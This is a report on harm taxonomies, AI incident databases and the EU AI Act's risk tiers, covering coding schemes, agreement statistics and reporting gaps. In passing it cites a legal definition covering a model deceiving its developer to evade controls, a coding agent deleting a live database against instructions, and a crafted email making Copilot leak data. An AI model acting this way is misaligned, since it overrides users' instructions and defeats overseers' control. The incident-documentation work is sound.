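# Empirical Harm Taxonomies in AI Regulation: Risk Classification, Monitoring and Audit

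## Risk tiers in AI law and records of AI harm

A harm taxonomy is a defined set of categories for sorting the harms that artificial intelligence (AI) systems cause, for instance by type, cause or severity. It is empirical if its makers built it from recorded cases or tested it on them. Several public databases together hold thousands of such cases, mostly from news reports. Lawmakers have begun to regulate AI by the level of risk a system poses. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), in force since 1 August 2024, does so in particular detail. It places each AI system in a legal category, called a risk tier, that determines what the companies behind the system must do. Regulators and companies could use classified records of past harm to check those placements and to decide what to document, what to monitor after release and what auditors should test.

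### Why the AI Act has tiers

The AI Act covers both spam filters and software that helps decide who gets a loan or a job. A single set of duties would either burden spam filters needlessly or leave the lending and hiring software almost unregulated. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 26 Risk-based approach*, one of the paragraphs before the Act's articles that explain the legislators' reasoning, the type and content of the rules should follow the "intensity and scope of the risks" that AI systems can generate.

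The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's mark-up of the whole Act with the latest changes. The Act contains no formula for combining the two, and no company calculates a score to find its tier. The legislators weighed probability and severity for each use in advance and wrote the results into lists.

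Most duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer, such as an employer that buys recruitment software, uses the system under its own authority.

| Tier | What belongs there | Main duties | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ten listed practices | A ban on sale, use or both, with some exceptions | 2 February 2025; 2 December 2026 for the two newest bans |
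| High-risk: listed uses (Annex III) | Sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring | Risk management, documentation, a check before release, monitoring afterwards | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk: regulated products (Annex I) | AI in products such as medical devices | Broadly the same, fitted into existing product law | 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency duties only | Chatbots, generators of synthetic media | Telling people that they are dealing with AI; marking synthetic output | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marking by generators already on the market |
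| No specific duties | Everything else | Only the general duty to support staff's understanding of AI | 2 February 2025 |

The prohibited practices include building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images, and inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. In 2026 the legislators added bans on generating realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent and on generating child sexual abuse material. The bans on manipulative techniques and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities apply only where the practice causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Most of the other bans have no such condition, so evidence of harm matters less for them.

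The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks throughout the system's life, train the system on data that meet quality criteria, and write technical documentation. Before release, the system must also undergo a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the legal requirements. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems currently require an outside body for this assessment, and providers of other systems do it themselves. After release, the provider must collect and review data on the system's performance, which is known as post-market monitoring, and report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the rules once a system is on sale. Deployers have fewer duties, though some must assess the effect on fundamental rights before using a system.

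A system can carry transparency duties and high-risk duties at once. A chatbot that interviews job applicants would be an example.

### Two routes into the high-risk tier

The first route is through the EU product safety laws listed in Annex I, which cover particular kinds of product, such as medical devices. An AI system takes this route if it is either such a product or a safety component of one, and if the product law requires a third-party assessment before sale.

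The 2026 amendments narrowed the first condition. Software used only for convenience, user assistance or performance optimisation no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The amendments also removed machinery from the products to which the high-risk requirements apply directly. The European Commission, the EU's executive, must instead add matching requirements for AI in machines to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

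The second route into the high-risk tier is Annex III, which lists sensitive uses. Whether a system falls under it depends on the intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. If two companies sold nearly identical text-ranking software, one for sorting job applications and the other for warehouse inventory, only the first product would be high-risk. The Act exempts some systems within the listed areas, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task, but it never exempts a system that profiles people.

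The routes tend to cover different harms. Product law is mainly about injury and property damage, which victims usually notice. Much of Annex III is about decisions on people, who may never learn that software was involved in a decision against them. An applicant whom a ranking tool places near the bottom, for example, gets the same rejection letter as every other rejected applicant. Records that depend on somebody noticing and complaining will therefore probably contain more about systems covered by product law than about those in Annex III.

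General-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots, fit neither route because they have no single purpose to check against a list. The Act covers them in a separate chapter, which regulates models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. Providers must document their models. Those whose models match or exceed the most advanced must also assess and reduce "systemic risk", meaning serious effects on public health, security, fundamental rights or society that can spread through the many products built on one model. These rules have applied since 2 August 2025.

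The tiers apply again once a company builds a model into a product. A recruitment tool that runs on another company's language model is a high-risk system, and the tool's provider must meet the high-risk duties. The Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the tool's provider needs to comply. One company's model may therefore cause an incident with the tool for which another company bears most of the legal consequences.

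### The amended timetable

Most high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the Annex III rules to 2 December 2027 and the product rules to 2 August 2028. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

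Its recitals cite delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. The standards matter because a system that conforms to a harmonised standard (one the EU has formally recognised) counts as meeting the corresponding legal requirement. According to the European Parliament, the two European standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and an extended one that August. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, which covers quality management at AI providers.

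The Act's high-risk rules also exempt systems put on the market before the relevant date, unless their design later changes significantly. Under Recital 39 of the amending regulation, one lawfully sold unit is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. Read literally, this means a vendor that sells recruitment software to a single employer in November 2027 could keep selling the unchanged version to others without taking on the high-risk duties. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. For several years, an incident database will therefore contain cases from high-risk uses in which the system was exempt from the high-risk rules.

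### Hazard, risk, incident and serious incident

This field distinguishes between harm, hazard and risk, which people mix up in everyday speech. Harm is the injury or loss. A hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to harm, and risk is how probable and how severe that harm would be. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) gives the example of a chemical plant, where an explosion is a greater risk if many people live nearby. The risk is greater because the consequences would be worse, even if the plant itself is identical.

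The most widely used definitions of AI incidents and hazards come from a paper written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose expert group on AI incidents spent over 18 months on the wording. An AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. An AI hazard is an event or series of events that could plausibly lead to harm in this way but has not. Both terms are broad, since psychological harm counts as harm to health and misuse outside a system's intended purpose counts as use. The definition of a serious incident can also cover an accumulation of smaller ones.

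The AI Act defines only serious incidents, which providers must report, and not incidents in general. Its definition sets a higher threshold for most kinds of harm.

| Harm to | OECD: AI incident | OECD: serious AI incident | AI Act: serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Any injury or harm to health | Death or serious harm | Death or serious harm |
| Critical infrastructure | Any disruption | Serious and irreversible disruption | Serious and irreversible disruption |
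| Rights | Violation of human rights, or breach of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights | The same, if serious | Infringement of EU-law obligations meant to protect fundamental rights |
| Property and surroundings | Harm to property, communities or the environment | The same, if serious | Serious harm to property or the environment |

In the row on rights, the OECD requires a serious violation for a serious incident, while the AI Act does not use the word "serious". Read literally, the Act would count unlawful discrimination against one applicant as a serious incident, though it might not count a broken wrist. This part of the Act also requires that somebody infringed a legal obligation, which a news story can suggest but cannot establish. The OECD includes harm to communities, which the Act's list covers only if it also fits one of the other rows.

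*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares definitions of AI incidents and finds that the AI Act's is based on harm that has happened and excludes near misses. California's law on the most advanced models uses a different term, "critical safety incident", which includes one kind of event that need not hurt anyone. In such an event, a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and materially increases catastrophic risk by doing so. New York has adopted the same definition.

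### The public records

Three databases supply most of the material for work on AI harm.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) collects published reports of events in which an AI system allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. It groups all reports of one event under a single record. Its editors do not judge whether the allegations are true, according to the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026).

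The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) uses language models to search a daily feed of world news for events that fit the OECD's definitions of an incident or a hazard, and to label each one by type of harm, severity and other features, according to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. In autumn 2026, the OECD counted about 18,700 incidents and hazards in AIM.

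The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository began in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk, according to the OECD's catalogue entry *AIAAIC Repository*. It is now an open public-interest resource, and it also covers controversies and automated systems that are not AI in the usual sense.

The same event can be classified differently under the AIID, the OECD's definitions and the AI Act. Suppose a factory robot swings dangerously until a worker nearby cuts the power. The AIID counts this as an incident because something outside the system prevented the injury. Under the OECD's definitions it is a hazard, the category that includes near misses. Under the AI Act it is not a serious incident as long as nobody is hurt and nothing is badly damaged. If the robot had detected the fault and shut itself down, Atherton and McGregor would usually exclude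 the event from the AIID's incidents because a built-in safeguard had worked. Totals from different databases are therefore not comparable. They also depend on how much AI harm reaches the news, and the OECD expects its monitor to hold only a subset of all incidents and hazards.

### From a reported event to a legal decision

Risk tiers are based on forecasts of harm. The EU's legislators put recruitment software in the high-risk tier because they expected such software to do serious damage if nobody controlled it, and the tier also applies to products that did not exist when they voted. An incident record is written after the event and covers one system and usually a few people. How can incident records be used to correct risk tiers?

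The EU AI Act leaves room for using records of harm. The Commission may add uses to Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, or remove them, and harm already caused is among the criteria it must weigh. Providers must consider data from their own post-market monitoring when they evaluate risks. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* says that the organisation's incident monitor, AIM, should help identify AI applications that may need regulatory attention. The European Commission (2025) cited the OECD's incident pages in a footnote to its draft guidance on serious incidents. None of this settles how far regulators can rely on collections of press reports. A use with few recorded incidents may be safe, or its victims may seldom find out that they were harmed.

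In an invented case, a software company sells a tool that ranks job applicants. Forty employers in the EU use it on a total of 200,000 applications a year. A newspaper reports that the tool ranks applicants over 50 lower than younger ones at one of these employers. The company is the provider and the employers are deployers. Recruitment is an Annex III use, and the example assumes that the company first sold the tool after 2 December 2027, so the high-risk rules apply in full.

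Between the ranking and any official response lie several steps, and different people carry them out:

1. **Event.** The tool ranks older applicants lower, if the newspaper is right.
2. **Report.** Someone notices a pattern, and a journalist publishes it.
3. **Coded record.** A database editor or a language model opens a record and assigns categories to it: discrimination, employment, a level of severity.
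4. **Estimate.** An analyst combines the record with others to judge how often such tools do this, and how badly.
5. **Legal decision or audit test.** An authority opens an investigation, the Commission reconsiders a list, or an auditor compares rankings across age groups.

Much of the information needed is already missing at the second step. The newspaper reported a lower ranking, but not how much lower or whether it led to a lost interview. EU law forbids age discrimination in employment but allows some differences in treatment that an employer can justify. Even a confirmed gap in ranking might therefore not be an infringement, and without an infringement there may be no serious incident to report.

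The scale of the harm is equally uncertain. If the fault lies in settings that this one employer chose, it affects the ranking of roughly 5,000 applications a year, assuming the employer receives an average share of the 200,000 sent to all forty. If it lies in the model that all forty share, it affects all 200,000. The AIID would probably hold one record in either case, since the newspaper described one event. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether harm by one model across many separate deployments counts as one incident or many.

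## How harm taxonomies classify incidents

A newspaper story about a biased ranking tool becomes usable data only after a person or a language model codes it by assigning it categories from a taxonomy. Some taxonomies sort incidents by the harm people suffered, and others by the cause. To decide whether recruitment software should stay in Annex III, the European Commission would mainly need records of harm. The software's provider would also need records of causes, because it has to fix the fault.

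### Taxonomies of harm

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, developed its AI Harm Framework out of a year spent annotating about 100 incidents from the AIID. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, require four elements before an event counts as AI harm:

- an entity, such as a person, a company or a place
- harm to that entity, or a reasonable probability of harm
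- an AI system
- a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour

Hoffmann and Frase count a harm as AI harm only if it would not have happened had the AI system been absent or behaved differently, though AI need not be the only cause. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi ran into a wall because staff had failed to apply its brakes after a maintenance check. Hoffmann and Frase do not count this as AI harm, since the train's AI played no part. They do count the death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber in Arizona in 2018, because the car's model had trouble recognising jaywalkers.

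The framework then divides harm into tangible and intangible. Tangible harm is material, so an outsider can observe it or verify it later, as with a broken arm, a lost income or a damaged car. Outsiders usually cannot observe intangible harm, such as bias or a violation of rights, directly, even if they can observe its consequences. One incident may involve both. A model that the Dutch tax authority used to detect welfare fraud wrongly accused thousands of families. The accusations put many of them into debt (tangible) and fell disproportionately on immigrants (intangible).

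Hoffmann and Frase separate tangible from intangible harm because CSET's annotators disagreed more often about intangible harm. In one case, a Scottish football club's automatic camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball and missed the match. Some people would call that a disappointment, and others would say the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress.

Harm that occurred is a "harm event", and harm that reasonably could have occurred is a "harm issue". If a self-driving car fails to detect a red light and hits a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, the incident is a near miss, which is a harm issue with an imminent potential for harm. If the junction is empty, the incident is an ordinary harm issue.

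CSET's version of the framework for the AIID distinguishes actual from potential harm only when the harm is tangible, because news reports rarely had enough detail to do so for intangible harm. This is a limitation for Annex III uses such as recruitment, where the harm is often intangible.

A broader taxonomy comes from the AIAAIC Repository. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) lists nine types of harm: autonomy, physical, psychological, reputational, financial and business, human rights and civil liberties, societal and cultural, political and economic, and environmental. It divides these into 69 specific harms, such as loss of due process or damage to public health. Coders may assign as many as apply, and they mark each one "actual" if the sources explicitly state that it happened or "potential"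 if the sources suggest that it is reasonably likely.

More than 25 volunteers worked on this taxonomy from June 2023. They drew on earlier taxonomies, human rights charters and over 1,500 entries in the repository, then asked outside experts for comments. Between February and April 2024 they tested it in nine rounds, producing over 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents. After each round they looked for incidents that people had coded differently and revised the definitions. Nobody outside the working group had tested the taxonomy when the paper appeared, so the exercise doesn't show that newcomers would apply it consistently.

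The domain taxonomy of the MIT AI Risk Repository has 7 domains and 24 subdomains. The domains include discrimination and toxicity, malicious actors, and safety failures and limitations of AI systems. Its developers compiled the taxonomy from risks described in earlier sources, and it was only later used to classify incidents. Sidhu and colleagues group it with harm taxonomies, although its categories are subjects of concern rather than types of harm. It has no specific category for death, financial loss or property damage, so classifying incidents by those harms requires a second scheme.

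### Taxonomies of causes

Coders using the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF) record what the system involved in an incident was for (recognising faces, say), what technology it used, and what technical failure caused the incident. They also mark each label "known" or "potential". Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) explain in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that the taxonomy includes these modifiers because public reports are incomplete. A report of a wrongful arrest, for instance, may establish that police used facial recognition but omit all details of the model. An expert can still record unrepresentative training data as a potential failure. An auditor could decide to run a test based on that label, but a court should give it little weight.

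MIT's causal taxonomy has three fields:

- **Entity:** did a human, an AI system or something else cause the harm?
- **Intent:** was it intentional, unintentional or unclear?
- **Timing:** did it arise before or after deployment?

The first two fields help separate misuse from malfunction. Timing is probably less informative for incidents taken from the news. Developers rarely publish details of their work, and Hoffmann and Frase expect the AIID to underrepresent incidents that happen before release.

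These schemes predate the spread of AI agents, which carry out tasks by using tools such as email, code editors and databases. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a catalogue of 487 agent-related records from 2022 to September 2026. The catalogue's fields cover the agent's role in the event, its autonomy, the tools it could use, how the event began, whether a safeguard worked, and the evidence in the source. Older databases may mention such facts in a record's text, and the CSET taxonomy has an optional field for autonomy, but none consistently requires all this information.

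The registry also separates realised harm from demonstrated weaknesses. In July 2025, a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database after repeated instructions to change nothing, and the registry lists this as realised harm. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. Kumar and colleagues list that case as demonstrated only, because no customer is known to have been harmed.

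The registry records even a required field as missing when the sources do not establish the information. Information on safeguards was so sparse that Kumar and colleagues left it out of their statistical analysis. Better forms for coding press reports will not fill such gaps, though a provider's own logs might.

| Taxonomy | What coders classify | Categories | Origin | Legal usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
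| CSET (AIID version) | Each harm to an entity | Tangible: injury, financial loss, damage. Intangible: harmful content, differential treatment, rights | A year of annotating incidents | Separates injury and damage from harm to rights, but includes injuries far too minor for a serious incident |
| AIAAIC-based | Each harm in an incident | 9 types, 69 specific harms | Earlier taxonomies, rights charters, over 1,500 recorded cases | Helps to find cases that affected a particular right |
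| MIT domain | The incident as a whole | 7 domains, 24 subdomains | Risks described in earlier sources | Rough sorting by subject |
| GMF | The system involved | Goal, method, failure; each "known" or "potential" | Developed for AIID incidents | Suggests causes to test or control |
| MIT causal | The incident as a whole | Entity, intent, timing | An earlier taxonomy of paths to dangerous AI | Helps to separate misuse from malfunction |
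| Agent Incident Registry | A disclosed event, campaign or vulnerability | Role, autonomy, tools, trigger, safeguard, outcome | 17 kinds of public source | Supplies test cases for agents |

### From source reports to a code

Coding starts with deciding which reports belong together. Kumar and colleagues collected 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates to reach their 487 records. The OECD's monitor labels each article separately and gives the event the most common label. If two of three articles describe a hazard, the event is classified as a hazard, even if the third article correctly reports an injury. Long-running cases are harder. Paeth and colleagues point out that nobody can say exactly when the Dutch benefits scandal began or ended, or whether each family's ordeal should count as a separate incident.

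The coder then condenses the reports into a summary of which system was involved, who used it, who was affected and what happened to them. People who later work only from the summary cannot see any details it leaves out.

Classifying an incident often requires a rule about which harm takes priority. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) coded 1,331 incidents involving children, giving each one code for harm to an individual, one for harm to a wider population, and one for the main failure. In one incident, a fourteen-year-old died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversation with a companion chatbot. Jiao and colleagues coded the individual harm as physical (loss of life) because their rule was to use the reported outcome. They coded the failure as over-reliance or misleading human-like design. A count of only the psychological harms in this dataset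 would therefore miss one of the best-known cases of psychological harm from a chatbot.

In another case, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The incident was coded as loss of rights and freedoms because the student was not injured. For 112 of the 1,331 incidents, the reporting had too little detail to assign any individual-level harm category.

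Finally, the coder records confidence, which the schemes define differently. In GMF, the labels "known" and "potential" show how firmly the sources support a cause. Kumar and colleagues rate 457 of their records as high-confidence and 30 as medium, partly based on whether they could access the original source. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) tests a list of security risks for language-model software against 6,639 incidents. It uses three language models to classify each incident and treats agreement between them as a sign of confidence. The models can agree on a wrong answer, particularly if all three are given the same misleading article. A regulator who receives a "high-confidence" record should check how that confidence was measured.

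### Coding by language model

Classifying incidents by hand is slow. Paeth and colleagues reported in 2024 that the AIID held more than 750 incidents, of which 214 had CSET classifications and 188 had GMF classifications. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that ran the whole database through a language model, using two calls per incident.

In the first call, the model reads all the reports, writes a summary, lists the harms, and assigns MIT domain, subdomain and causal labels. In the second, it rates the severity of each harm across ten categories based on CSET's. It receives only a structured list of harms for the second call, because commentary in the news reports had led to wrong ratings. This probably reduces the influence of emotive headlines, but errors in the first call carry over into the second.

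The tool also rates whether the reports contained enough information and stores a short reason for every decision so that people can trace mistakes. Mylius's spot checks suggested that the tool's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points for roughly 20% of incidents. The AI Incident Database discloses that the MIT labels on its site were generated automatically.

The same tool assigns each incident to one of four AI Act risk levels, from unacceptable to minimal. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a small test of this label and the others. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently coded ten incidents using only the raw reports, then discussed their differences and agreed on final labels. Eight language models coded the same ten incidents.

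Several models did as well as the human baseline on severity, domain and cause without any changes to their instructions. The models did much worse on the AI Act levels, where four of the eight agreed with the consensus less than chance would predict. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 to analyze the errors and propose five clarifications to the instructions. With all five added, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline on every taxonomy.

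There are two reasons to be cautious about that result. First, the clarifications came from errors on the same ten incidents used for the test. MIT plans to hold back other incidents for a proper check. Second, the human baseline measures how well the two reviewers agreed before they talked, but the models were compared with labels the reviewers had discussed and corrected. A model as accurate as one reviewer would therefore tend to beat the baseline.

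### How often coders agree

Percentage agreement can be misleading. If nine in ten incidents belong to one category, two people who always choose that category will agree perfectly, even without reading the incident reports. Cohen's kappa, Krippendorff's alpha and Gwet's AC1 correct for chance agreement, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning the agreement expected by chance.

Besides the studies by Jiao and colleagues and by MIT, four others have relevant figures, though only one of them concerns harm categories as such:

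- Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, had people and a model decide whether incidents matched a precise question, once about injuries from autonomous vehicles and once about chatbots.
- *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) covers how organisations responded to incidents, in 32 subcategories.
- *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) covers what was done to repair harm. Three people coded a sample of 200 AIAAIC incidents before a model coded the rest of the 1,060.
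- For *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), two researchers checked harm labels that a model had given to 60 Reddit posts.

| Study | What was coded | Human with human | Model with human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiao and colleagues | Harm category; failure; worst-case flag | Alpha 0.73; alpha 0.67; kappa 0.58 | Not tested |
| MIT | Severity; AI Act level | Weighted kappa 0.31; 0.56 | Varied by model; four of eight below 0 on AI Act level at first |
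| Mengesha and colleagues | Match to a question: vehicles; chatbots | Kappa 0.56; 0.68 | Kappa 0.69; 0.81 |
| *When AI Fails, What's Next?* | Responses to incidents | Kappa 0.76 | Kappa 0.84 and 0.88 |
| *What Comes After Harm?* | Repair actions | 93% | 87% accuracy |
| *Move Fast and Mend Things* | Whether the model's harm labels were right | 71.7%; AC1 0.645 | 89.2% of labels right |

By a common convention, an alpha above 0.80 supports firm conclusions and one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports tentative ones. The best figure for human coding of harm in this table, 0.73, falls in the tentative range. Causes were somewhat harder to code than harms in the same study, and Jiao and colleagues treat all their findings about failures as provisional. Their coders disagreed most about contested boundaries, such as the one between improper and malicious use. The worst-case flag, which marks cases where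 the reports could not confirm that harm had fully happened, had the lowest agreement. Coders will probably have similar trouble distinguishing incidents from hazards.

In two of the studies, the model agreed with people more than the people agreed with each other. One explanation is that a model tends to choose the typical reading, while each person has a few idiosyncratic ones. But Mengesha and colleagues had only three or four human raters per topic and call their test a sanity check. One model-human pair agreed perfectly, and they suspect this was because the rater had seen the model's labels. Some individual results were also weaker than the overall scores. On the narrower question of whether a vehicle incident involved the specified injury or damage, the model scored 0.51, compared with 0.80 between humans.

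The 89.2% in the Reddit study is precision, the share of assigned labels that were correct. It does not account for harms the model failed to label. Those omissions could matter more than a few wrong labels to a regulator looking for early signs of a new problem.

None of these studies could test whether the reports themselves were accurate. If a newspaper wrongly blames a hiring tool for a manager's decision, two careful coders and a good model will probably all record the same mistake.

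### The ranking tool under two taxonomies

The CSET taxonomy and the AIAAIC-based one both cover the newspaper's report that the invented tool ranks applicants over 50 lower, but they produce different records.

A coder using CSET's taxonomy for the AIID would record differential treatment based on a protected characteristic, which is an intangible harm. Financial loss is less clear. Hoffmann and Frase define it as being unable to keep, have or get something monetary, and a salary would qualify. But the newspaper has not reported that anyone lost a job, so the coder could record financial loss as at most a harm issue.

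A coder using the taxonomy of Abercrombie and colleagues would probably choose two specific harms. The first, under human rights and civil liberties, is discrimination, defined as unfair or inadequate treatment, or an arbitrary distinction, based on a characteristic such as age. The second, under financial and business harm, is opportunity loss, which includes losing the chance of a job. The coder would mark the opportunity loss as potential.

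The records differ in three ways that could matter to an authority.

**The missed interview.** It fits opportunity loss directly. In CSET's taxonomy it counts as financial loss only if it costs somebody money.

CSET's differential treatment label is safer to apply than discrimination as Abercrombie and colleagues define it, because it requires less judgment. A coder can record differential treatment from the rankings alone, but discrimination also requires deciding whether the treatment was unfair or arbitrary. Some age distinctions are lawful, so the coder has to guess at something close to the legal question, with only a news story as evidence.

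**The technology.** Suppose the tool uses no machine learning and deducts points for each year since graduation under a hand-written rule. CSET's AIID taxonomy excludes rule-based software, so there would be no AI harm to record. The AIAAIC-based taxonomy also covers algorithms and automation, so the record would stay.

The cause is even less certain. The MIT causal label for the entity should be "human" if the employer's own settings produced the gap and "AI" if the model did, but the newspaper gives no basis for choosing. GMF suits this case better because a coder can enter biased training data as a potential failure without deciding whether it was the cause.

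Other schemes would exclude the case. The OWASP analysis uses a biased hiring tool as its example of an out-of-scope incident, because the bias is not a security vulnerability. The Agent Incident Registry excludes non-generative ranking software. An authority that searched only those two collections could easily conclude that hiring tools cause no harm.

### One taxonomy or several

Several researchers see this variety as a defect. In *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) compared the AIID with the AIAAIC Repository and found their data fields incompatible. The AIID had no field for a system's purpose or the sector affected, and the AIAAIC Repository had none for the affected parties. Agarwal and Nene propose a common schema of 30 fields, including severity, cause and eight kinds of harm. They also object to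 some of the AIAAIC Repository's entries, such as smog from gas turbines at an xAI data centre, which they argue should not be listed as an AI incident because no AI application caused it.

Taxonomies can also use the same word for different harms. Jiao and colleagues use "sexualisation" for cases such as one in Almendralejo, Spain, in 2023, where students used an app to make fake nude images of their classmates. Abercrombie and colleagues define the word as sexual interest in a technology. An analyst who merged the two datasets by label would count unrelated harms together.

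Categories also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a taxonomy based on technical methods and designed before the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. It would classify most current incidents as "other". Harm categories should last longer, since a broken arm is the same injury whatever software caused it, but they sometimes need additions too. Jiao and colleagues had to add categories for compulsive use and dependency because the general taxonomies they started from could not represent such cases without losing information.

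People usually defend having several taxonomies on the grounds that they are used to answer different questions. The AI Incident Database (AIID) hosts the CSET, GMF and MIT taxonomies side by side, and according to its *List of taxonomies*, contributors remain responsible for their own taxonomies. Sidhu and colleagues defend this approach, arguing that conflicting legal definitions cause friction because they determine obligations, whereas several taxonomies can usefully describe different aspects of the same incident.

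The reply is partly convincing. A single schema could record both that applicants suffered differential treatment and that skewed training data may have caused it. But somebody would still have to decide how finely to divide harms and causes, and a telecoms regulator and a children's charity would want different divisions.

Language models also make it easier to use a variety of taxonomies. Mylius supports automated coding partly because a model can apply a new taxonomy to old records. Recoding cannot recover facts that no journalist reported, however, and any published trend may shift when the model or its instructions change. MIT intends to reclassify the full set of AIID reports with a new model and revised instructions, so analysts will have to avoid comparing the old labels with the new ones.

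But the reply deals only with differences between taxonomies. When two people apply the same taxonomy to the same incident and choose different categories, they are answering the same question, and at least one of them may be wrong. Most of the agreement figures above measure this kind of disagreement, and adding taxonomies does not improve them.

### When a category triggers a duty

The case for several taxonomies is even weaker when a category has legal consequences. A researcher can publish separate counts of discrimination under CSET's definition and Abercrombie and colleagues' and explain the difference, but the provider of the ranking tool must determine whether the event is a serious incident that it has to report under the AI Act. The category then works as a legal definition, and by Sidhu and colleagues' own argument, conflicting definitions have to be reconciled.

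In a study of a thousand incidents, random coding errors may partly cancel out, and an agreement score of 0.7 may be good enough to show which harms are common. But a legal decision concerns one company and one event, so an error is not offset by others. If the coder is wrong, the provider either takes on a duty it does not have or fails to report an incident that the authority should know about.

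The legal categories also depend on facts that a coder usually lacks, such as the intended purpose stated in the provider's documents. MIT's reviewers worked from incident reports alone and were told not to use outside knowledge. That was a sensible way to compare them with the models, but their agreement shows only that people draw similar conclusions from the same news stories, and is not evidence that those conclusions are legally correct.

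Legal classifications can become outdated as soon as the law changes. MIT published its validation on 30 June 2026, about four weeks before the amendments to the AI Act entered into force. An app like the one in Almendralejo would probably now fall under the new bans on fake intimate images and child sexual abuse material. If a database had put such an app in a lower tier in June, the same incident would now need a new label.

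Databases could handle this by keeping the legal label separate from the description of the harm. The record of the ranking tool would include what the newspaper reported, which group was affected and how certain each fact is. A separate field would hold the suggested AI Act tier, the version of the law used and the name of whoever assigned the tier. After an amendment, reviewers would need to check only that field. Formal vocabularies for the Act's terms could make the review easier, but a lawyer would still need the provider's documents to confirm the tier.

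## What incident counts show about severity and frequency

Incident records contain only indirect evidence of the two parts of risk, probability and severity. A record shows that an event reportedly happened. To estimate probability, an analyst also needs to know how many similar events went unreported and how often people used the same kind of system without trouble. To rate severity, the analyst has to compare different kinds of harm, such as a broken wrist and a lost job.

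### How events get into a database

According to Mengesha and colleagues, six things have to happen before a public database includes an event. Someone has to detect the harm and recognise that AI had a part in it. A record has to survive and reach a person willing to report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition of an incident. If half of the remaining events got past each stage, fewer than 2% would end up in the database.

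Some harms are much more likely to be recorded than others. A fatal crash involving a self-driving car is sudden and obvious, and a regulator may well investigate it. Mengesha and colleagues contrast such cases with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises residents of certain postcodes. No single borrower can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone identifies the pattern. Credit scoring is an Annex III use, so the European Commission would want to know about this kind of harm.

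The AIID also depends on who sends in reports. When Mengesha and colleagues checked, 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. Most contributors seem to submit articles they happen to come across, though some use keyword alerts or translation software to look for more. The database therefore depends heavily on what these 123 people read. AIM's automated search avoids this problem, but it finds only incidents that journalists have written about.

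At the time of that check, AIM held about ten times as many entries as the AIID, partly because of how AIM counts. It groups news within a rolling four-day window, so an article published weeks after an event may create a second entry. It also includes stories about general trends. Mengesha and colleagues found 77 AIM entries for 2025 that matched a question about chatbots and self-harm in the United States. After they removed duplicates and general stories, three individual cases remained.

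The AIID has fewer duplicates, but a single entry can cover one person or thousands. A language model found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. It estimated that these entries described two instances of harm for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Two entries account for nearly all of the increase. One is based on a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the publication of that statistic explains most of the apparent rise in harm.

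### Worker-related incidents in two databases

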